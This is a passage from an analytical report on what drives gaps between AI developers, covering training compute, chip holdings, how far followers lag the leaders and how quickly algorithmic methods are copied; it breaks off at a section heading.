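| LifeArchitect, as in the study | 4 × 10^27 | +2.9 |
| Epoch AI, from chips and training time | 1–6 × 10^26 | +1.7 to +2.3 |
| Epoch AI's list of large models | 6.4 × 10^25 | +1.5 |

Compute is still the largest part in every row, but it no longer explains everything. The lower figures also remove the odd model effect of −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 made poor use of its compute compared with OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B did well by Meta's standards. With compute at +1.5, the model effect is close to zero, so GPT-4.5 may have been smaller than the study assumed rather than inefficient.

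Mertens and colleagues recognise that the guesses are uncertain and repeat the analysis without those 16 models. Compute remains the largest source of frontier progress, and the best late model becomes DeepSeek-V3. But the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is also questionable. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 operations matches the rule of six only if all 671 billion parameters are counted. The rule normally counts only the active ones, which gives 10^24.5, or 18 times less.

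DeepSeek-V3 scores 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, or about 73% after correcting for guessing, which puts it 1.8 above Llama 2 70B in log-odds. If all parameters are counted, compute accounts for 1.5 of that gap. If only active parameters are counted, compute accounts for about 0.5, and better methods, data and know-how must account for the rest. Mistakenly counting all parameters would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be the main reason it ranks at the bottom of the company table.

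The slope is another weak point. When Mertens and colleagues fit only the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.467 instead of 0.789. At that rate, the 5,000-fold growth adds 1.7, about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The estimate of shared progress rises from a factor of 7.5 to a factor of 51. The subset has only 61 models, and errors in the compute figures tend to flatten a slope, so 0.467 may be too low. But these models are the closest to the frontier, and the headline result relies on a slope estimated mostly from much smaller ones.

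### Rivals at the same date

The study's numbers allow a rough decomposition of the gap between two competitors, though it doesn't include one. GPT-4.5 came out about two months after DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024, and scored 0.7 higher in log-odds. OpenAI used roughly 20 to 180 times as much compute, based on Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 and active parameters for DeepSeek-V3. Depending on which slope is used, that difference should have produced a gap of 0.6 to 1.8. So compute alone is enough to explain OpenAI's lead here, and on most of these assumptions DeepSeek got more performance from each operation.

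Another pair of models from the same months points the other way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic's model was smaller, so its coding advantage that winter didn't come from more training compute.

The regression can't show which of these cases is typical among the American leaders. Its efficiency estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are within a factor of 1.6 of each other, but the error margins are many times wider than that. It also gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, because there are too few models to estimate a changing one, so a company that learned a great deal in 2024 would appear to have a few unusually good models.

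### Robustness checks and outside evidence

The results barely changed when Mertens and colleagues bent the S-shaped curve in two directions, replaced the three periods with quarters and with a smooth monthly trend, or added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers. They also tested whether the slope on compute changed over time, since some methods help large models more than small ones. The slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the error on that increase (0.19) is larger than the increase, so the data are consistent with anything from no change to a substantial one.

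Repeating the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, gave a similar result at the frontier, with compute's share at 73–75%. But shared progress rose to a factor of 11, and the spread between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique. In the closest work, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what the best fine-tuned models achieve at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted a curve that lies above 98% of the models from one period, then tested it on models from the next. For MMLU-Pro and three other tests, the curve hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025, and the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. For mathematics, the curve kept rising.

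This supports the finding that compute sets the level on MMLU-Pro and fits the flat period effects after 2023. The two studies share much of their data, so they are less independent than they look. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models score close to the best fine-tuned ones on MMLU-Pro but far below them on mathematics and instruction following, so post-training makes little difference on MMLU-Pro. Developers now compete largely on agent work and coding, where post-training matters much more, and a regression on those skills might well attribute a bigger share to company know-how.

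### What the company effect contains

The company effect includes everything about a developer that raises its scores at equal compute, so it is broader than the hidden algorithm that "secret sauce" suggests. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. Talent and tacit know-how belong there too. The regression estimates only the combined effect of these factors.

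Data may be the largest of these factors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly estimates why matching GPT-2, a 2019 model, became 600 times cheaper in seven years. It attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, and 2.5 to tuning the software for particular machines. The author says he is not an expert and made the estimate quickly. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that seems to come from clever methods comes from carefully choosing training text.

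Distillation makes it even harder to separate compute from know-how. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its R1 reasoning models. V3's total of 2.8 million chip-hours includes 5,000 for all of its post-training but excludes the compute that went into R1. In the regression, a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs therefore looks efficient, whether that model is its own or a competitor's. Some of a follower's apparent know-how may actually come from the leader's compute.

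### Reasoning models and the period after March 2025

Mertens and colleagues exclude the ten available reasoning models because they have no figures for the compute these models use while answering. Including them leaves the Shapley shares unchanged but makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. Today's leading models all reason at length, so the study describes a kind of model that is no longer at the frontier. An update would need a second term for the compute used while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models score noticeably higher on very hard mathematics and on cyber tasks when evaluators allow them more compute than published tests usually do.

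The trend in the headline also broke soon after the data end. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. A tenfold saving equals 0.789 in the regression's units, more than all the shared progress Mertens and colleagues measured over two and a half years. OpenAI used the saving to build a better model with a smaller final training run.

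OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. The regression counts only the final training run. If a company discovers a better recipe because it has the compute to run more experiments, its advantage appears as a company effect even though it came from compute.

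## Computing power as a driver of gaps

A developer with more chips than its rivals can gain a lead by training larger models, running more experiments, or serving more customers and spending the revenue on more chips.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and serving at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a developer's chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. The figures below come from the methodology, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which also covers 2024.

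| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |

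OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using the mix Nvidia was then selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill came to 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI may have overstated it. Google and Meta own far more chips than the table shows. They use many of them for advertising and recommendations, and Google also rents many out, so Epoch AI had to guess what share their AI labs get.

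The order may have changed since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### How chips become a lead

The most obvious advantage of more computing power is a larger training run. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. On 100,000 H100 chips working at 35% of their top speed, that would take about five and a half months. On 10,000 chips it would take four and a half years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. A developer with few chips has to train a smaller model or find a method that needs less computation.

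Most research compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from the shares of spending.

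| Company and period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million | about $109 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million | about $189 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax about 15-fold on final training runs and about 40-fold on everything else. It outspent Z.ai 18-fold and 24-fold, respectively. Comparing only the sizes of final training runs therefore understates how far these companies trail OpenAI in compute. OpenAI's figures are also from an earlier year, and its budget has grown a lot since. These figures all measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations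 than of spending.

These shares are also evidence of how much followers can copy. A follower that could learn from the leaders which ideas work could skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% is consistent with this, but much of it comes from Hailuo, the company's family of video models. Without Hailuo the share is 12.2%, though Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't also remove the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Followers apparently still spend a lot on experiments of their own.

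Serving models competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. This competition is intensifying. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the large cloud companies would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Better software and hardware partly ease the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

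A developer that can meet this demand earns money to buy more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In May, the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in xAI's data centres. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have much less AI revenue to reinvest in compute.

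### The argument that a tenfold deficit is too much

Epoch AI's spending figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai indicate the size of the Chinese companies' compute deficit. The figures below compare compute spending in millions of dollars, with the Chinese companies' spending scaled up from part of 2025 to the full year.

| Company | R&D compute | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
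| Z.ai | 366 | 18 | 384 |
| MiniMax | 189 | 51 | 240 |

Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on computing power as the two Chinese companies combined, and OpenAI about 26 times as much. The gap is widest in serving models to users, where Anthropic spent 150 times as much as Z.ai. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its internal projections, and Z.ai's leave out the cost of servers it owns, but neither problem is likely to change the comparison much.

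Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through efficiency. If both sides can use an efficiency improvement, the gap stays tenfold, so the follower needs improvements that help it much more than they help the leaders.

A developer with less compute could try to keep up by inventing better methods faster. Scarcity pushes developers towards efficiency, and they risk less when they try an unproven idea on a small training run. DeepSeek has produced several methods that others adopted. But inventing methods takes experiments, which require compute. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of it. Some inventions, such as the transformer, are also more useful to developers with more chips.

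Followers can copy leaders' methods quickly. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold with roughly half the compute. It scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. But even a follower that learned a leader's method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy followers, as Epoch AI notes, particularly when followers publish their models, but followers gain more because they have more to learn. Barnett's count of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 suggests how much a follower can take from other developers.

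A follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI considers this the most promising of the three options because it helps the follower much more than the leader. It guesses, with low confidence, that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

### What the observed lags imply

The lag formula from the first section allows a rough test. At the illustrative growth rate used there, with effective compute rising 13.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap should produce a lag of

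**ln 10 / ln 13.5 = 2.303 / 2.603 ≈ 0.885 years, or 10.6 months**

Epoch AI measured shorter average lags, of four months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese ones. Inverting the formula shows that a leader L months ahead has 13.5^(L/12) times the follower's effective compute, which is 2.4 times for four months and 4.6 times for seven. If the followers really have a tenth of the leader's chips, they must be making up a factor of between two and four by other means, which agrees well with the guess in the April essay.

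The result depends on how fast efficiency grows, though. The table below repeats the calculation with training compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency growing at several rates. These rates cover the 2- to 6-fold range in Bengio and colleagues and go up to 10-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), infer a rate of about 3.5-fold from the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Their estimate includes post-training, but it relies on only two model families to link compute to task length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares individual models directly and gets a median of about 10-fold, but calls this method "quite unreliable".

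| Efficiency growth per year | Growth of effective compute | Lag expected from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by lags of 4–7 months | Factor recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 12.0 months | 2.2–3.8× | 2.6–4.6 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 10.2 months | 2.5–4.9× | 2.1–4.1 |
| 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 9.7 months | 2.6–5.3× | 1.9–3.9 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 8.1 months | 3.1–7.3× | 1.4–3.2 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 7.1 months | 3.7–9.8× | 1.0–2.7 |

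In the last row, a tenfold gap predicts a lag of almost exactly seven months, which is how far Chinese models trail, so the followers need hardly any special advantage to explain their position. The evidence that they recover a factor of two to four is therefore only as strong as the evidence that efficiency grows about 3-fold a year.

The size of the deficit is just as uncertain. The tenfold figure comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, but the lags were measured using whichever Chinese or open-weight model was best at the time, often one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Those developers' total compute is hard to estimate, and according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI's data on chip users so far cover only American developers. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's chips would lag by seven months if it made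 up none of the deficit in other ways. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the chips would have to make up a factor of five to ten to match the measured lags.

The calculation also treats a gap in total compute as a gap in effective training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more at larger scale. If so, a tenfold gap in chips produces a more than tenfold gap in effective compute, and the followers recover more than the table shows.

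Finally, the lag stays constant only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the gap in total compute between China and the United States has stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap has too. It also thinks the compute gap may soon widen because of limits on chip sales and on China's own chip output. If the leader's compute grew 5-fold a year and the follower's only 4-fold, a tenfold gap would become 12.5-fold after a year, and the lag would grow by about a month.

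### Developers that don't fit

Compute is a poor guide to the ranking of the leading American companies. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the differences in chips at the end of 2025 would by themselves put Google about two weeks behind OpenAI, Anthropic two months behind, Meta two and a half months and xAI four and a half. But in September 2026 Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI. Google had nearly as many chips as OpenAI, yet by July 2026 its models trailed the leading Chinese models on one index. Google's chip count is uncertain enough that it may have had fewer chips than Anthropic, but it certainly had far more than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

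Meta made poor use of its computing power in 2025. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 of them, and Meta never released the model. The company then hired heavily and started again. Its next model, Muse Spark, was about two months behind the record in April 2026, close to the gap expected from Meta's share of the chips.

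DeepSeek did much better than its compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that R1, its first well-known reasoning model, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. At 15-fold annual growth, a gap that size would take ten months to close, but DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in four to nine months, depending on the test. This case may not generalise, because reasoning training gave an unusually large gain in efficiency while developers were all still learning how to do it.

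xAI has come close to the frontier faster than any other newcomer. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, years after its main rivals started. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 rented H100s in 2024. By September of that year it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running in its own data centre, Colossus 1, and by February 2025 it had about 200,000. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it was only about a month behind the trend in the best ECI scores. Compute doesn't explain all of this progress, because a developer with the money to buy chips can also hire people.

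xAI then stalled despite its computing power. Epoch AI lists xAI's second site, Colossus 2, as the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. But Grok 5, planned for the first quarter of 2026, still hadn't appeared in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article. In November, Musk told a user that Grok 4.8 could not beat Claude Opus 5.5, but that he expected Grok 5 to do so, perhaps in another two or three months. Musk has also said that his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training and serving software from scratch. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

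xAI has never had the most compute overall. It had about as much as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and half as much as Anthropic a year later, and it reached the frontier by concentrating its chips on very large training runs. But a lack of chips is probably not the main thing holding xAI back, because its rival Anthropic has been renting all of Colossus 1 since May 2026. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, seems to have judged that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to xAI.

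### Whether smaller developers eventually catch up

So far the question has been how far behind a follower is at a given moment. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, look at the long run. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a small one whose budget never grows. They call the small developer's models "meek", after the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth. Both developers benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods, so their effective compute after t years is

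**small developer: E₀ × (h × a)^t  and  frontier developer: E₀ × (h × a × i)^t**

where h is the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar, a the improvement in methods and data, and i the growth in the frontier developer's investment. With the paper's values of 1.36, 2.8 and 3.0, the small developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year and the frontier developer's 11.4-fold. After t years the small developer is where the frontier was after 0.55t years, so it falls another 5.4 months behind every year. Lags of Chinese and open-weight models haven't grown like that, presumably because their developers' budgets have grown too.

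Yet the difference in performance can shrink to zero while the lag in months keeps growing. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, both developers eventually approach it and the difference vanishes. If the measure has no limit, the difference vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log E, which itself grows extremely slowly.

The gap between the same models can therefore narrow on one measure and widen on another. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human. Fogelson and colleagues extend METR's trend for the frontier and assume that the small developer follows it at 0.55 times the speed. They get these results with constants that they describe as stylised, not as forecasts.

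| Years since the two were level | Longest task, frontier | Longest task, small developer | Frontier's advantage on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 22 percentage points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 points |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 7 points |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | 1 point |

People who need help with one-hour tasks would eventually have little reason to pay for the frontier model, but the small developer's model would fall further and further short for anyone who wants to hand over a year-long project.

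Whether smaller developers catch up in a way that matters thus depends first on whether a certain level of capability is enough for a given use. For some dangerous uses, such a level may exist. A model does most of its harm once it can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, and limiting a rival's compute would only delay the rival in reaching that point. In a direct contest, however, a slightly better model can win every time. Attackers looking for flaws in software and defenders trying to fix them first may be in such a contest.

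Catching up also takes time. The difference in scores widens before it narrows, and in the table the frontier's advantage on one-hour tasks is still growing after two years. A small developer can catch up while the frontier's investment keeps growing, but only if hardware and methods keep improving for the small developer too. Leaders can slow its progress a great deal by keeping their best methods secret. If secrecy cut the small developer's yearly gain from methods and data from 2.8-fold to 1.5-fold, the developer would need almost 14 years, instead of about seven, to reach the level that the frontier reaches in four.

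## Algorithms and how fast they are copied

How long a smaller developer needs to catch up depends on how fast methods improve and how soon it can adopt the improvements. An algorithmic advance raises A, the efficiency term in effective compute. Researchers call the factor by which A rises the advance's compute-equivalent gain, so an advance with a gain of 3 triples A. Some valuable methods have almost no compute-equivalent gain because they make a model cheaper to run but barely change the cost of training it.

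### Two examples

DeepSeek's work on attention mainly reduces the computation and memory needed to run a model. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The model stores some numbers for every earlier token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, which is a serious problem for agents that read hundreds of thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to shrink it. The model merges neighbouring entries into one compressed entry, scores the compressed entries for relevance and attends only to the highest-scoring ones, while keeping the most recent tokens in full. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

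In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, several layers of the network share one cache and store most of it in four-bit numbers. This reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. For a million tokens, the main cache takes up 0.9 gigabytes, while the first model's would take up 389 gigabytes, roughly the memory of five H100 chips.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the technique behind OpenAI's o1, raises capability directly. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a central estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining compute, with gains ranging from 1- to 100-fold depending on the model and benchmark. A tenfold gain is plausibly bigger than the gain from the transformer, at least on those tests.

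However, the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because training has nothing to strengthen when every attempt at a problem fails. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the method began to work partly because base models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Epoch AI similarly thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

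### How fast methods improve

The best-known historical estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Tadepalli reports that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three. For image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months, which is nearly the same rate.

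Newer estimates are mostly higher, up to 60-fold a year, and no more precise. They vary partly because one method picks a capability level, finds successive models that reach it with less compute, and fits a trend line through them. With few models, the result can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

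Ho's statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that dropping this assumption could change its estimate a great deal. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of the well-known figures near threefold describe the cost of training, while another describes the cost of running a model.

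Experiments avoid some of these problems and give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using many combinations of published recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newest recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest, an improvement of only 24% a year. Newer datasets helped more, but recipe and data together improved efficiency by only 57% a year.

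Small experiments like these leave out reinforcement learning and miss methods that mainly help large models, such as those that keep a huge training run stable. Still, the mismatch is large. At Ho's current best guess of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

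### Gains that grow with scale

One explanation is that a few methods become more valuable as developers use more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. For most components, removal less than doubled the compute needed. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older network design, made the model 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times.

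They then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, an early-style transformer and a modern one. For each design they plotted the error against compute, after subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove. If the remaining error falls as a × C^(−α) for the old design and b × C^(−β) for the new one, the gain from switching is

**gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)**

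where C is the compute the new design uses and k is a constant that depends on a, b and α. If both designs improve at the same rate with compute, β equals α and the gain is the same at every scale. This was roughly true of the early and modern transformers. Between the LSTM and the transformer, β was larger than α, so the gain kept growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. The "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more training text, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10^16 operations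 would have gained only about 20-fold, less than it gained from better hardware over a decade.

The weakest part is the extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the headline figure depends on the curves staying straight over another factor of 100,000 in compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho's study, and better data might explain the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't check the finding on real models because too few of them had suitable compute figures.

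If the finding is right, a leader's measured algorithmic progress partly reflects its growing supply of chips. In the extreme case where methods and data have stopped improving and all progress comes from scaling up, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be where the leader was when it had that much. With compute growing 5-fold a year, the developer would trail by ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Followers actually trail by about four to seven months, so either the best followers have much more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or they are still gaining a lot from better methods, better data and the leaders' own models.

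Followers may also be able to look for different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence but suggests that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke attributes Chinese developers' less compute-intensive attention methods to their shortage of chips. They looked for ways to do less computation, while American developers at first added compute.

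### What it costs to invent a method

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already divided methods into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale, and estimated their gains from published results. Barnett estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each method by adding up the compute used in the original papers' experiments. The table combines both estimates for four methods.

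| Method | Compute in the original paper (operations) | Estimated gain | Mainly helps at large scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 20–50× | Yes |
| Rotary position encoding, 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | 1.7× | No |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | none in operations, but 2–4× faster | No |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7–11× (for the technique in general) | Yes |

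Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, so they can be very large without using all their parameters for every token. The estimate of an 11-fold gain comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which also differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues use only a twofold gain.

Google's researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations Barnett studied needed almost no computation to validate, typically because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing them could still take a lot of hardware. Barnett found that a compute cap at the level used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic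 progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the median such innovation will need 10^24 operations and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, closed companies' methods and later tests at full scale. But researchers under a cap would economise on compute, so a cap might block fewer innovations than his count suggests.

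Barnett and Gundlach can both be right about compute limits, although they appear to disagree. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such limits could slow algorithmic progress substantially. But the transformer took little compute to invent, and its advantage was already visible at 2017 scales. Most of its value came later, to developers with enough compute to use it. A chip shortage therefore reduces the benefit developers get from a method like this more than it reduces their ability to discover it.

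An idea that looks useless or only slightly helpful in a small test is a harder case. A developer with few chips may drop it, or may waste a large run on one that worked only at small scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Sanderson and colleagues tested some methods themselves on two versions of a small GPT-2-style model. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

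| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention methods in the last rows do better on the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected of methods that depend on scale, but neither beats the baseline at either size. The combined gain from the methods that should help equally at any scale falls by nearly half on the larger model. Two sizes this close together are too few to establish a trend, and the training runs stopped early. The Gundlach experiments covered a wider range of sizes and retuned the learning rate for each, so they are better evidence that some gains stay constant.

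### How followers rebuild a method

Published methods are the easiest to copy. A developer that is behind can also work out a method from how a rival's product behaves, or start from little more than the knowledge that the rival succeeded.

| Advance | Who rebuilt it | Time | What the follower had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | DeepSeek, in V3 | 8 months | a full paper |
| AlphaFold 2 | an academic team (RoseTTAFold) | 7 months | an outline of the design |
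| o1-preview | DeepSeek, in R1 | 4–9 months, depending on the test | a product and OpenAI's description |
| o1-preview | Anthropic, in-house | about 2 weeks, by hearsay | a product and OpenAI's description |

The AlphaFold 2 case is informative because the academic team knew little about how the system worked. According to Epoch AI, they knew that it used attention on sets of related protein sequences and that a single trained system predicted the structure. They didn't know the exact architecture, the training objective or the training tricks, which DeepMind published on the same day the team's RoseTTAFold paper came out. Since RoseTTAFold was less accurate, a full match would have taken longer than seven months.

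Reasoning models spread even faster. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models. One likely reason is that they already had strong base models and only had to add a new stage of training. Epoch AI's two-week figure for Anthropic is based on word of mouth, and it covers only getting the method to work in-house, not turning it into a product.

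OpenAI's lead was longer than the table suggests. Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the project behind o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before its release. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1 came out. OpenAI therefore got more lead time from keeping the method secret than from the difficulty of copying it.

### Why copying takes experiments

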